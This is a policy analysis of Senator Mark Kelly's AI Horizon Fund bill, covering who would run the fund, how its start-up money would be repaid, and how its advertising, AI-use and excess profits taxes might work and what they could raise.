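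Safety was never as prominent in the fund's design as workers and infrastructure, the only two purposes listed in the roadmap's summary of the fund. Many pages later, Kelly suggested that the fund could also pay for research on responsible AI and support government agencies in "red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking an AI model to find out how people might misuse it. Such testing costs very little compared with unemployment benefits, so leaving it out saves the fund almost nothing.

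The programs Roll Call describes are for workers and small businesses, but the bill states the fund's purpose more broadly. Roll Call quotes a passage about using the money to "expand economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits" while reducing the harms of AI adoption. That passage could arguably cover a cheaper power supply as a community benefit and safety testing as a way to reduce harm, but it doesn't create a program for either.

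### Who would control the money

According to Roll Call, a council of AI experts would oversee the fund. Roll Call does not say who would appoint them, how long they would serve, or whether they would decide how to spend the money or only advise. It also doesn't mention seats for industry, although Kelly's roadmap included companies among the fund's advisers. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, praised the bill for "bringing labor and workers to the table", but a seat on the council would give them much less influence if the council can only advise.

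How the council's members can be chosen depends on how much power it has. Under the Constitution, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint anyone who exercises significant federal authority, such as deciding who gets federal grants. If the council had that authority, Congress could require that some members come from unions, but a union could not appoint its own leader to a seat. If the council only gave advice, its members could be chosen in almost any way.

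Senator Mark Warner, who helped lead the March letter on AI data, has a competing bill that is clearer about who would run the fund. Under his *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), the Secretary of Labor would head a board inside the Labor Department that includes the Secretaries of Education and Commerce, and would appoint other members. The board would administer a temporary fund, and employers, labor and government would have equal numbers of seats, according to *AI Workforce Legislation Introduced* (2026), a summary by HRCI, which certifies human resources professionals.

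With Warner's board, voters would know whom to blame if the money went to bad programs, but the fund's priorities could change with each administration. Kelly wrote in the roadmap that he wanted the fund to be both accountable and insulated from short-term political or business pressures, but those aims conflict. For example, long, staggered terms would protect council members from a new president but make it harder to replace members who spent the money badly.

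Even a powerful council would have limited control over how the money is spent. The bill sets unemployment benefits at a minimum of 75 percent of former wages for 26 weeks, and the council presumably couldn't pay less than that to spend more on training. It would mainly have discretion over the grants, and there might not be much money left for those if benefits took most of it.

### The $30 billion start

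New taxes take time to bring in money. The Internal Revenue Service has to write rules, companies must adapt their accounts, and the first full returns can arrive more than a year after a law passes. The $30 billion appropriation would let programs begin before then. Taxpayers would put up the money, and the technology companies would repay it through the fund.

In the roadmap, Kelly instead suggested drawing part of the initial investment from federal programs "no longer relevant or useful in the modern economy", though he didn't name any. Taking money from old programs would not have left the new fund in debt. But nearly every federal program has defenders in Congress, and he would have had to overcome their opposition before the money could help workers.

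Roll Call reports only that the fund would repay the appropriation "over time". It gives no schedule or interest rate, and it does not say whether repayment or the programs would come first in a bad year. That order could greatly affect the programs' funding. Suppose the taxes normally raised $10 billion a year, of which $3 billion went to the Treasury and $7 billion to programs. If income fell 40 percent, to $6 billion, and the Treasury still took its $3 billion, the programs' funding would fall 57 percent, to $3 billion. If the programs came first, they could have the whole $6 billion, but repayment would take longer.

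These numbers are only an illustration. Kelly's office had not told Roll Call how much the taxes would raise when it published its report.

### What happens when a trust fund runs short

The closest precedent is probably the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which Congress set up in 1978. It pays coal miners disabled by lung disease when no mining company can be held responsible or the responsible one has gone bankrupt. Its income comes from a tax on coal, so an industry pays for harm to its workers, much as Kelly intends. The tax never raised enough, so the fund borrowed from the Treasury almost every year and borrowed more to pay the interest. In 2008 Congress in effect forgave about $6.5 billion of the debt and refinanced the rest, but the borrowing continued. Miners kept their benefits, but taxpayers in general paid much of the cost that coal companies were meant to cover.

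Coal declined for much of that time, whereas AI is growing fast, so Kelly's fund has a better chance of repaying what it owes. The resemblance is still worrying, because a fund can repay the Treasury only if its tax raises enough money, and Congress is unlikely to cut off benefits to sick or unemployed people to enforce repayment.

Congress has been just as accommodating toward road builders. The Highway Trust Fund depends on fuel taxes, and the federal gasoline tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, while construction costs have risen and cars have become more efficient. Rather than raise the tax, Congress has moved more than $250 billion from general revenue into the fund since 2008. It also set aside part of the fuel tax for public transit in 1982 and used part to reduce the deficit for several years in the 1990s. Congress could likewise redirect money from Kelly's fund, perhaps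 to the power lines he left out of the bill.

Social Security, by contrast, must cut benefits when its income and trust fund can't cover them. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a watchdog expected a 24 percent cut in 2032. If Kelly's fund had a similar rule and had to cut unemployment benefits by the same percentage, a worker promised 75 percent of her former wage would get 57 percent.

A third possibility is to charge the companies more. The Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet access, works this way. Telephone companies pay a percentage of certain revenues, mostly from long-distance and international service, and the Federal Communications Commission adjusts the percentage every quarter to cover the fund's costs. Those revenues have shrunk as people moved to the internet, so the rate has risen from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 30 percent. Phone companies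 generally pass the charge on to customers. Axios' *Republicans make moves on taxing Big Tech for broadband* (2021) reported that three Republican senators wanted to study whether companies such as Google should pay into the fund.

Kelly joined two of those Republicans, Roger Wicker and Todd Young, in reintroducing the proposal, according to Senator Ben Ray Luján's announcement, *Luján, Wicker, Young, Kelly Reintroduce Bill to Explore Collecting USF Contributions*. Their bill provides only for a study, but it shows that some Republicans have been willing to consider making large technology companies pay into a fund with a public purpose. The history of the phone charge is also a reason to draw a fund's income from several taxes, as Kelly's plan does, in case one of them raises less over time.

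How reliably his three taxes would raise money depends on why people were losing work. The fund works well if companies replace workers because AI has become cheap and useful, since AI use, and income from the tax on it, would grow along with unemployment claims. In an ordinary recession, advertising and profits would fall just as claims rose, and the fund might have to cover those claims too, because Roll Call mentions no requirement that AI caused a person's job loss. A collapse in AI investment would be worse still, since many of the newly unemployed might come from the companies that were supposed to pay the taxes.

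Profits are also less widespread among leading AI companies than Kelly assumed when he wrote in the roadmap of their "enormous profits." In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on excess profits would raise nothing from them until they became profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI, so much of the fund's early income would have to come from companies like these.

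The Treasury might not be well placed to rescue the fund either. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, as Ramzanali notes, so mass displacement would shrink the government's general income while increasing demands on the fund. A reserve built up in good years would help, but the fund would have to pay off its start-up debt at the same time.

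## The taxes on digital advertising and on AI use

Senator Mark Kelly offered three ideas for raising money in the roadmap as "a starting point for conversation", and the bill uses two of them. The idea of raising money from the profits of AI-powered advertising tools became a tax on digital advertising revenue, and the idea of raising it from AI windfalls became the tax on excess profits. Kelly dropped the third idea, a charge on heavy use of power, water and land. The bill also taxes AI use, which was not among the three ideas.

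Seven weeks before Kelly introduced the bill, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, proposed a charge similar to the one Kelly dropped. On 6 August 2026, Wyden shared a draft that would end federal tax breaks for data centers and put a new excise tax on them, according to Leddy, a reporter for the tax news service Checkpoint. The tax would help the communities and workers most affected by the centers' construction.

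Kelly had many other options. Ramzanali's survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator lists 34 ways to tax AI, without recommending any, and sorts them largely by who would pay. Ten fall on data centers, including fees for water and electricity. Two fall on chips and three on data. Ten more fall on AI companies and their products, including those most similar to Kelly's taxes: a token tax, a digital services tax, a tax on advertising that relies on surveillance, and a windfall profits tax. Five are general reforms, such as a higher corporate income tax. The remaining four are automation taxes that employers would pay, for example when they lay people off. Kelly's bill includes none of these four, so most employers would pay only indirectly, through higher AI prices.

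### The advertising tax

The largest technology companies would pay a tax on their digital advertising revenue, according to Roll Call. Gene Sperling, the former White House economic adviser, called the bill's revenue proposals "admirably detailed", but Roll Call's report gives no rate, threshold or exemption for this tax or the one on AI use.

The tax base differs from the roadmap's idea in two ways that make the tax easier to collect. In the roadmap, Kelly referred to ad tools "powered by AI". Google and Meta use machine learning to choose nearly every ad they show, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would have struggled to separate those tools from others. Kelly also referred to profits, which a multinational company can shrink on paper by booking costs in the United States and income elsewhere. Revenue from ads shown to Americans is harder to move. But a tax on revenue doesn't account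 for a company's costs, so it can take most of the profit of a company with thin margins.

A House bill shows the kind of detail such a tax needs. The bill, from Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, would tax a company's US digital ad receipts above $2.5 billion a year at 50 percent, according to PolicyRisk's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act*. It would cover banners, search ads, full-screen ads that appear between pages, and sponsored results on shopping sites, according to BillTrack50's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025). Including sponsored results would extend the tax to Amazon, which sells them to merchants on its site.

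If Kelly's tax had the same $2.5 billion threshold and a rate of 5 percent, both of which are assumptions, a company that sells $40 billion of digital ads in the United States would owe 5 percent of $37.5 billion, or about $1.9 billion. If the company keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it makes $12 billion and would lose about 16 percent of that to the tax. A company with the same sales that keeps only 5 cents of each dollar makes $2 billion and would lose about 94 percent. At Auchincloss's rate of 50 percent, each company would owe $18.75 billion, which is more than its profit.

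Auchincloss's rate would make little sense if the only aim were to raise money, but some supporters of advertising taxes want to change how the companies do business. Brookings traces the idea to a 2019 article by the economist Paul Romer, who argued that a tax on ad revenue could push the big platforms toward ad-free subscriptions. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2024) likewise proposes a flat tax with a high rate and a low threshold. It argues that ad revenue rewards companies for holding people's attention regardless of the harm, and that AI gives them stronger tools for doing so. The tax would cover even smaller publishers such as the *New York Times* but would exempt subscription income.

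A tax like this raises less money the better it works, which is a problem for Kelly because he has unemployment benefits to pay for. If Meta moved its users to paid subscriptions, Romer would get what he wanted, but the AI Horizon Fund would lose a source of income. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, object that the debate over AI taxes jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they were trying to achieve. For Kelly's purpose, a moderate rate that leaves the advertising business mostly as it is would be better.

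The tax base for digital advertising is large and concentrated in a few companies. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that favors more progressive taxes, estimates that a small number of online platforms took in about $250 billion from US ad sales in 2025, or about 56 percent of all US advertising. Television, radio, newspapers and direct mail together had about a quarter. States usually exempt advertising from sales tax, and ITEP argues that this exemption may once have helped local newspapers but now mostly benefits companies like Alphabet, Meta and Amazon.

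### Who would end up paying for the ads

Jason Goldman, the former White House digital officer, says in Senator Mark Kelly's collection of endorsements that industry would pay for the bill, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". Whether he is right depends on tax incidence, meaning who bears a tax after prices, wages and profits adjust. The company that sends the money to the IRS may bear only part of the tax.

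Several European countries have introduced similar taxes since 2019. France taxes 3 percent of large companies' revenue from certain digital services, and Britain taxes 2 percent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Austria has a 5 percent tax on digital advertising alone. Part of the reasoning is that ordinary taxes miss the enormous value that companies get from their users' data. Appleby applies this argument to American states in *Subnational Digital Services Taxation*.

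Google responded in November 2020 by charging its customers an extra 5 percent for ads shown in Austria and 2 percent for ads shown in Britain, matching each country's tax rate. The following year it added a 2 percent fee in France, where the tax is 3 percent.

Those fees don't prove that advertisers bear the tax, because Google sells most of its ads by auction and advertisers can offset a fee by bidding less. Suppose a shoe shop thinks a click on its ad is worth $1.00. If Google adds a 5 percent fee, the shop can bid 95 cents, and the click still costs it about a dollar. If the other bidders do the same, the auction price falls by about 5 percent, and Google is left with less than before once it passes the fee on to the government.

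How much this happens depends on how carefully advertisers bid. A large retailer's software will adjust to the fee quickly, whereas a plumber with a fixed monthly budget may get fewer clicks for his money. Google also sets minimum prices, which don't fall just because bids do. Over time, a platform could make up the loss by showing more ads per page, which would shift the burden to its users. Advertisers and their customers therefore probably bear some of the tax, but less than the fee on the invoice.

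In 2021 Maryland became the first state to tax digital advertising specifically, at rates from 2.5 to 10 percent that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. It exempted broadcasters and news organizations. Legislators then barred companies from passing the tax on to customers as a separate fee or line on the bill, though companies could still raise their prices if they didn't show the tax as the reason. A federal appeals court ruled the ban unconstitutional in August 2025, a decision noted in Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. The court saw the ban as a restriction on speech because it stopped companies from telling customers about the tax when they paid for it.

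Congress would face the same problem if it tried to hide Kelly's tax. Google could add an "AI Horizon Fund fee" to every invoice and let advertisers complain to their senators, even if the advertisers had lowered their bids enough that Google bore most of the cost.

Companies have also challenged the Maryland tax itself. A state judge struck it down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling the next year because the companies had skipped the required appeals through the tax authorities. Two of their main arguments would not work against Kelly's federal tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act bars only states and localities from singling out electronic commerce for tax, and the constitutional limit on burdening trade between states applies only to state taxes. A third argument, based on press freedom, could still matter. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on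 advertising that applied only to newspapers with more than 20,000 readers a week, because it saw the tax as an attack on the press. Kelly's threshold would also confine the tax to a few large companies that publish other people's words. The companies would certainly raise this argument, though a court might well decide that a search engine is different from a newspaper.

Despite the legal fights, Utah and Washington recently joined Hawaii, Maryland and New Mexico in taxing some or all advertising, according to ITEP, though the states' taxes work in different ways. A federal tax might cause more difficulty abroad. Successive US administrations have threatened tariffs over the European taxes, arguing that they discriminate against American companies. That argument would be harder to make if the federal government taxed the same companies on the same revenue.

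### An AI-use tax measured in kilobytes

The tax on AI use depends on the data that AI systems generate. In a post about his Bloomberg Tax column on the bill, the tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. He lists this among the bill's "odd choices". The size of a file is a poor measure of how much computing went into producing it or how much human work it replaced.

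A ten-kilobyte unit holds about 10,000 characters of plain English, or roughly 1,700 words or 2,500 tokens. A one-megabyte picture is 100 units, as much as 170,000 words of text. A minute of high-definition video could easily be 40 megabytes, or 4,000 units. If the tax is based on the size of the output, a law firm that used AI to draft all its contracts for a year might owe less than an advertising agency that made one short film, even though the law firm might have laid off more people.

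The same content can also come in different sizes. Software can often shrink a picture to a tenth of its size with little visible loss, so a company could cut its tax by compressing its files unless the rules prevented it. In the most common text encoding, a Russian letter takes up twice as much space as an English one, so an answer in Russian would be taxed more than the same answer in English. Many AI models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer, most of which the user never sees, and the IRS would have to decide whether to count them.

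Kelly's unit, the kilobyte, does have one clear advantage over the token. It is the same for every developer, which makes it harder to game, at least for plain text. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, asking how anyone would identify a single token. Developers can count their own tokens for billing, but each divides text in its own way, and the same page can come to a fifth more tokens with one company's model than with another's. A developer facing a tax per token could redesign its system to use fewer, longer ones.

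### Taxing the token or taxing its price

Because AI prices have fallen quickly, a tax on a fixed quantity of data works very differently over time from a tax on what the customer pays. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output from GPT-4, then its best model. Sixteen months later it charged 60 cents for the same amount from GPT-4o mini, a small model that was nearly as good at many tasks.

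A hypothetical developer sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for total sales of $1 billion. An assumed tax of 20 cents per million tokens, or a twentieth of a cent for each of Kelly's 10-kilobyte units of English text, would initially raise $20 million a year. A tax of 2 percent of the price, the lowest token rate in a House bill that PolicyRisk describes, would initially raise the same amount.

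| | Tokens sold | Sales | Tax of 20 cents per million tokens | Tax of 2 percent of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $10 per million | 100 trillion | $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Price falls to $1, same use | 100 trillion | $100 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Price falls to $1, ten times the use | 1,000 trillion | $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million |

When the price falls tenfold, the tax per token rises from 2 percent of the price to 20 percent without a vote in Congress. Inflation has had the opposite effect on the federal gasoline tax, shrinking it relative to prices. The tax on price stays at 2 percent, but its revenue falls by nine tenths if AI use doesn't grow, and use would have to grow tenfold to make up the loss.

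The tax on quantity has an advantage for a fund meant to support displaced workers, because its revenue would grow with AI use even while prices fell. A tax on price could raise less money in the years when AI became cheap enough to take over whole jobs.

The tax on quantity would be highest, relative to price, for the cheapest models. A tax of 20 cents per million tokens is 0.4 percent of the price of a model that costs $50 per million tokens, and 40 percent of the price of one that costs 50 cents. A small business using a basic model for its customer emails would pay a much higher rate than an investment bank using the best model. Congress could reduce this disparity by adjusting the tax to average prices every year, although the tax would then lose much of its advantage when AI gets cheaper.

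A tax on price has a different weakness because much AI has no separate price. Google puts AI answers in its free search engine, Microsoft bundles AI with its office software, and developers use their own models to write code. In these cases, the House bill bases the tax on the tokens' fair market value, so the IRS would have to estimate what they would have sold for. Kelly's advertising tax would cover part of this gap, because companies often pay for free services by selling ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the bill could tax the company once for generating an answer and again for the ad beside it.

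### Who would bear the AI-use tax

Customers would probably bear more of the tax on AI use than of the tax on advertising. A search engine has the same ad space to sell even when auction prices fall, but a company that runs AI models pays for chips and electricity for every answer and will not keep selling answers below cost. Where many companies offer similar models at prices already close to cost, nearly all of the tax would be added to the price. A developer whose model is clearly better has a larger margin to give up and might absorb some of the tax to keep customers. The leading AI developers are not yet profitable, so if "industry" pays the tax, some of the money would come from the investors who cover these developers' losses.

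Most heavy users are businesses, which would in turn pass some of the tax on to their own customers. For example, a parts maker might pay the tax when it uses AI to design a component, and a car maker might pay it when it uses AI to plan the assembly line. Someone buying the car would then pay a little of both.

The tax's effect on workers depends on what AI does in their jobs. It would make a call center worker slightly cheaper relative to an AI agent, which would protect that job a little. But it would also make the AI assistant that writes up a nurse's notes more expensive, even though that tool helps her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar split between automating and helping in their payroll data, but a tax on kilobytes would apply to both uses alike. Goldman was probably right that the cost wouldn't fall on workers *alone*, but the less careful claim that the industry would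 pay for everything is probably wrong.

### Whether the taxes hit the right companies

Advertising revenue is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has displaced. Meta could owe billions in advertising tax in a year when none of its advertisers laid anyone off. A company that sold AI agents to call centers but sold no ads would owe none of this tax, even if its agents replaced thousands of people.

The best defense of the advertising tax is that it doesn't need to measure displacement. It raises money where AI is already profitable, because better targeting increases what advertisers will pay, and the fund can spend that money on workers wherever they lost their jobs. Tobacco taxes pay for children's health insurance in a similar way. This defense is reasonable for a tax meant to raise revenue. But it weakens the argument Kelly made on the Senate floor that companies owe the money because AI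 learned from humanity's work, since Google was earning a fortune from search ads long before it had a chatbot.

Legislators in Connecticut have considered a tax aimed much more directly at displacement. Under Senate Bill 515, the state could put a surcharge on a company whose payroll fell while its output per worker rose, according to CT Mirror. Companies that kept their staffing steady and used technology to assist workers would be exempt. But payroll and output can also change this way for reasons unrelated to technology, such as when a manufacturer loses a customer and closes its least efficient plant. A company could also avoid the surcharge by moving staff to a contractor before bringing in AI. Kelly's taxes avoid these problems because they don't depend on layoffs.

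Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower and simpler taxes, reject the whole approach and name Kelly among its advocates. They think it is a mistake to tailor tax policy to AI when its economic effects are so uncertain. Leddy found that experts of different political views kept returning to neutrality, the principle that taxes shouldn't favor one way of doing business over another. That principle could also support a tax on AI. Ramzanali argues that current law already taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. If so, some extra tax on AI might bring the system closer to neutral. Congress could also make the system more neutral by removing existing tax breaks, as Wyden proposes for data centers, without having to define a unit of AI.

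### Useful AI and ways around the tax

Many economists would tax AI when consumers use it but not when businesses do. TaxProf Blog gives the example of taxing someone who asks ChatGPT for a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. A tax on a tool makes businesses use less of it and so produce less, and the government could tax their profits instead. Kelly's tax on generated data would do nearly the reverse of what these economists recommend if it fell mostly on business use.

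The argument depends on workers gaining when businesses have better tools. According to the same piece, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubt this will stay true with advanced AI and robots. If machines could do most jobs without people, a business with more machines would not need more workers or have a reason to pay them better. The payroll data does not completely fit either assumption.

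Critics of a "compute tax", which would fall on the computing power behind AI, make related points. The economist Brian Albrecht dismissed the idea in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), arguing that panic about AI is a bad starting point for policy. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, warns that it would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little for workers. Her point about investment has less force against Kelly's tax if the tax depends on where the customer is, because a company with computers in Canada would still owe tax on what it generated for users in Ohio. The effect on productivity depends mostly on the rate. A charge of 2 percent would hardly change a company's plans for AI, but one that grew to 20 percent as prices fell could.

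Some supporters want AI to spread more slowly. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-directs the MIT initiative that proposed the advertising tax, has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Anyone who agrees with him will count lower AI use as a benefit. But Kelly presented the roadmap as a way to keep America ahead in AI, and his fund depends on companies continuing to use AI.

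Customers can also keep using AI without paying the tax by downloading a publicly available model and running it on their own computers. No large developer then generates the data or sends a bill. If only the largest technology companies owe the tax, as Roll Call's report suggests, these customers would owe nothing either.

Whether customers would switch to their own models depends on the size of the tax. An insurer might spend $1 million a year on AI from a large developer and be able to do the same work with its own model for $1.05 million. If the developer passed on the full tax, a 2 percent rate would raise the insurer's bill to $1.02 million, which is still less than the cost of using its own model. A 20 percent rate would raise the bill to $1.2 million, and the insurer would switch. A fixed charge per kilobyte would therefore drive away more customers as AI got cheaper, because it would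 be a larger percentage of the price. Large users with their own engineers would tend to leave first, while most small businesses would stay and pay the tax.

Many companies that run their own models rent the computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so Congress could try to reach them with a tax on cloud computing, which Ramzanali lists among the data center taxes. The tax would also fall on a hospital storing X-rays or a retailer running its website, unless the cloud company could tell which customers were using AI. Cloud companies often can't see what their customers run, and many of those customers pay extra for that privacy.

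## The tax on excess profits and how much the plan could raise

The third tax in Kelly's bill depends on how much a company earns, so a developer that sold billions of answers at a loss would owe nothing. Excess profits taxes generally follow one formula:

tax owed = rate × (profit − normal profit)

If the rate were 30 percent and normal profit were set at $10 billion, a company that earned $15 billion would owe $1.5 billion, and a company that earned $10 billion or less would owe nothing. The main difficulty is deciding how much profit counts as normal.

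Roll Call says the tax would fall on "excess profits" by AI firms, but gives no rate, no definition of a normal profit and no test of what makes a company an AI firm. The missing test matters because Senator Mark Kelly's announcement refers to companies "benefiting the most from AI", which could easily include Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, even though it mostly sells hardware. Amazon rents computers to AI developers but also sells groceries. If the tax covered only profits from AI, the IRS would have to separate the two businesses, and Amazon would have an incentive to assign costs to the AI side. If it covered all of Amazon's profits, higher grocery profits would increase the tax.

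The tax would be the same whether a company's profit rose because it replaced its staff, invented something useful or faced less competition. Gene Sperling wrote in his endorsement of the bill that the money would come from those "profiting from AI-induced displacement of workers", but the formula can't be used to identify them.

### Two ways to define a normal profit

Legislators usually compare a company's profit with either its past average or a normal return on its capital, which is the money shareholders have put into the business or left in it.

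A hypothetical cloud company with $400 billion of capital earned an average of $20 billion a year before the AI boom and now earns $60 billion. If its past average counts as normal, it has $40 billion of excess profit and owes $12 billion at a rate of 30 percent. If a 10 percent return on capital counts as normal, it can earn $40 billion before owing anything, so it has $20 billion of excess profit and owes $6 billion.

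The difference would be even bigger for other kinds of company. The table uses the same 30 percent rate and 10 percent return, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Hypothetical company | Profit now | Past average | Capital | Tax based on past profits | Tax based on return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 60 | 20 | 400 | 12 | 6 |
| Search company with steady profits | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
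| Young AI developer | 10 | 0 | 150 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 21 |

Past profits are easier to measure because they are in old tax returns. But comparing a company's profits with its past profits spares one that has earned monopoly profits for years, and treats everything a new company earns as excess. The capital method avoids both problems, but it requires a figure for capital that companies and the IRS can agree on. That is difficult for technology companies, whose most valuable assets are often software and research. Accounting rules generally require them to count most of their own research spending as an immediate cost, so it never appears as capital. A company that spent $50 billion developing a model could therefore seem to earn a very high return on very little capital.

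Congress could also let each company choose its method, as it did in the Second World War. The total would then fall to $6 billion, all from the cloud company.

### What earlier taxes raised

In 1917 Congress set the normal return at between 7 and 9 percent of capital and taxed profits above it at rates from 20 to 60 percent. It raised the rates the next year. The taxes on excess and war profits brought in about $2.5 billion on 1918 profits, nearly four times as much as the ordinary corporate income tax. Companies could lower their tax by overstating their capital, for example by putting a high value on patents and goodwill, so Congress limited how much of these they could count. The tax authorities spent years on disputes over valuations, and Congress repealed the tax in 1921.

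The tax returned in 1940. Companies could measure their excess against most of their average profit from 1936 to 1939 or against a return on capital, and the rate reached 95 percent by the end of the war. In the 1945 fiscal year it raised about $11 billion, roughly a quarter of all federal revenue. High rates made companies careless with money. At a rate of 90 percent, an extra dollar spent on advertising reduced after-tax profit by only ten cents, and many companies advertised heavily even when they had little to sell to the public. Companies also filed tens of thousands of claims for a higher allowance, arguing that their prewar profits had been unusually low.

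These taxes raised so much because they applied very high rates to corporations across the economy, many of which were selling weapons to the government. Kelly's tax would cover far fewer companies, and no senator is likely to propose a 95 percent rate.

Europe's recent windfall taxes are closer in scale. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and energy prices soared, the European Union told its members to tax oil, gas, coal and refining companies on profits more than 20 percent above their average for 2018 to 2021. The minimum rate was 33 percent, and the European Commission expected the tax to raise about €25 billion. Britain used a simpler surcharge on all profits from North Sea oil and gas, which raised £2.6 billion in its first fiscal year and £3.6 billion in its second. Companies could avoid much of it by investing more, because the government gave generous deductions for new spending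 on oil and gas fields. In October 2022 Shell said it had not yet paid any of the surcharge because of its investments, despite very high global profits.

Italy did much worse. In 2022 it taxed energy companies on how much the difference between their sales and purchases had grown, using figures from their value-added tax returns. This difference is not profit, since it does not subtract wages and many other costs, and some companies refused to pay and went to court. The government had expected more than €10 billion and collected less than €3 billion that year. In 2023 it announced a windfall tax on banks but then let them put two and a half times the amount into their reserves instead. All the large banks did so, and the tax raised almost nothing.

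Kelly's drafters can learn more from Italy than from the wartime taxes. Companies have good grounds to sue if the tax measures profit poorly, and a generous alternative to paying it can eliminate the revenue.

### Who earns excess profits from AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be among the last to pay, because they are not yet profitable. Their losses could also reduce what they owe later, because US law lets companies deduct past losses from future profits, within limits. If Kelly's tax followed that rule, a developer could be profitable for several years before it paid much. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so its losses could also reduce any tax on SpaceX's other businesses. Under the capital method, a developer that had raised $150 billion from investors could earn $15 billion a year before owing the tax, if the normal return were set at 10 percent.

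CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* cites AI companies' lack of profits as one reason some people see no urgency in taxing AI. Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, said in the article that policymakers might get involved if AI companies started making strong profits. Kelly would sensibly have the tax in place before that happened, but until then chipmakers, cloud companies and advertising platforms would have to pay it.

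These companies are very profitable, but current law taxes little of that profit. Ramzanali, citing ITEP figures, reports that five of them received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. He also gives the effective tax rate for four of them, which is the share of profit they paid in federal income tax. The standard rate is 21 percent. Dividing each company's tax breaks by the gap between 21 percent and its effective rate gives a rough estimate of its US profit, assuming the rates and tax breaks are for the same year.

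| Company | Tax breaks in 2025 | Effective federal tax rate | Implied US profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $18.4 billion | 7.9% | $140 billion |
| Microsoft | $18.7 billion | 2.4% | $101 billion |
| Amazon | $17.4 billion | 1.4% | $89 billion |
| Meta | $13.7 billion | 3.6% | $79 billion |
| Nvidia | $6.8 billion | not given | not known |

The four companies with a rate together made about $410 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which make their money mainly from advertising, earned slightly more than half. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, earned the rest.

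Nvidia would matter much more if the tax compared current profits with past profits. Its worldwide profit after tax rose from about $10 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to about $120 billion four years later. That increase was bigger than Alphabet's and Microsoft's combined over roughly the same period, and about two fifths of the increase for all five companies. Such a tax would therefore fall heavily on Nvidia, whose customers include companies that are losing money on AI.

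The table also shows why Kelly needs to specify which profit he would tax. Companies often report much lower profits to the IRS than to shareholders, because tax law lets them deduct the cost of equipment sooner and gives them other breaks. The four companies with a tax rate in the table paid about $18 billion in tax, which implies about $84 billion of taxable income at the 21 percent rate. If the excess profits tax used taxable income, it would miss about four fifths of what they earned, and Amazon might have no excess profit at all.

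Basing the tax on the profits that companies report to shareholders would solve this problem, at least at first. Congress took this approach in 2022 with a 15 percent minimum tax on large corporations, but let them subtract the faster tax deductions for equipment. Companies building data centers would ask Kelly for the same treatment.

### A rough range for total revenue

An official estimate would come from the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates for Congress how tax bills would affect revenue. Kelly's office gave Roll Call no figure, so the range below is only a rough calculation to show which choices matter most.

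| Tax | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising | 2% of $250 billion: $5 billion | 10% of $250 billion: $25 billion |
| AI use | 2% of $100 billion: $2 billion | 5% of $200 billion: $10 billion |
| Excess profits | 10% of $50 billion: $5 billion | 30% of $250 billion: $75 billion |
| Total per year | $12 billion | $110 billion |

The advertising figures apply Britain's digital services tax rate (low case) and Maryland's top rate (high case) to ITEP's estimate of online platforms' US ad sales, ignoring any threshold. The AI-use figures are the least reliable because both the sales and the rates are guesses, and a charge for every 10 kilobytes could be a very different share of the price from the rates used here.

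Both excess-profits cases cover the same five companies and assume that Nvidia earns $100 billion in the United States. In the high case, the tax applies to the roughly $500 billion in profits that the companies report to shareholders, and half of that counts as excess. Half is plausible if the tax uses past profits as the baseline, because the five companies' combined worldwide profits have more than doubled since 2021. In the low case, the tax applies to about $150 billion of taxable income, and a third counts as excess.

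The excess profits tax accounts for most of the difference between the two totals. It could raise $5 billion or $75 billion from the same companies in the same year, depending on its rate and on how Congress defines profit and excess. How soon the AI Horizon Fund could repay its initial $30 billion also depends on the total. In the high case, the taxes would raise that much in a little over three months. In the low case, repayment would take two and a half years and leave nothing for workers in the meantime.

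The government as a whole would gain less than the table suggests. Companies could normally deduct the advertising and AI-use taxes as business costs, which would reduce their ordinary taxable income and perhaps their excess profits. Congress's estimators usually assume that a new tax of this kind lowers income and payroll tax revenue by about a quarter of what it raises. The fund would still receive the full amount, but the rest of the budget would lose some revenue.

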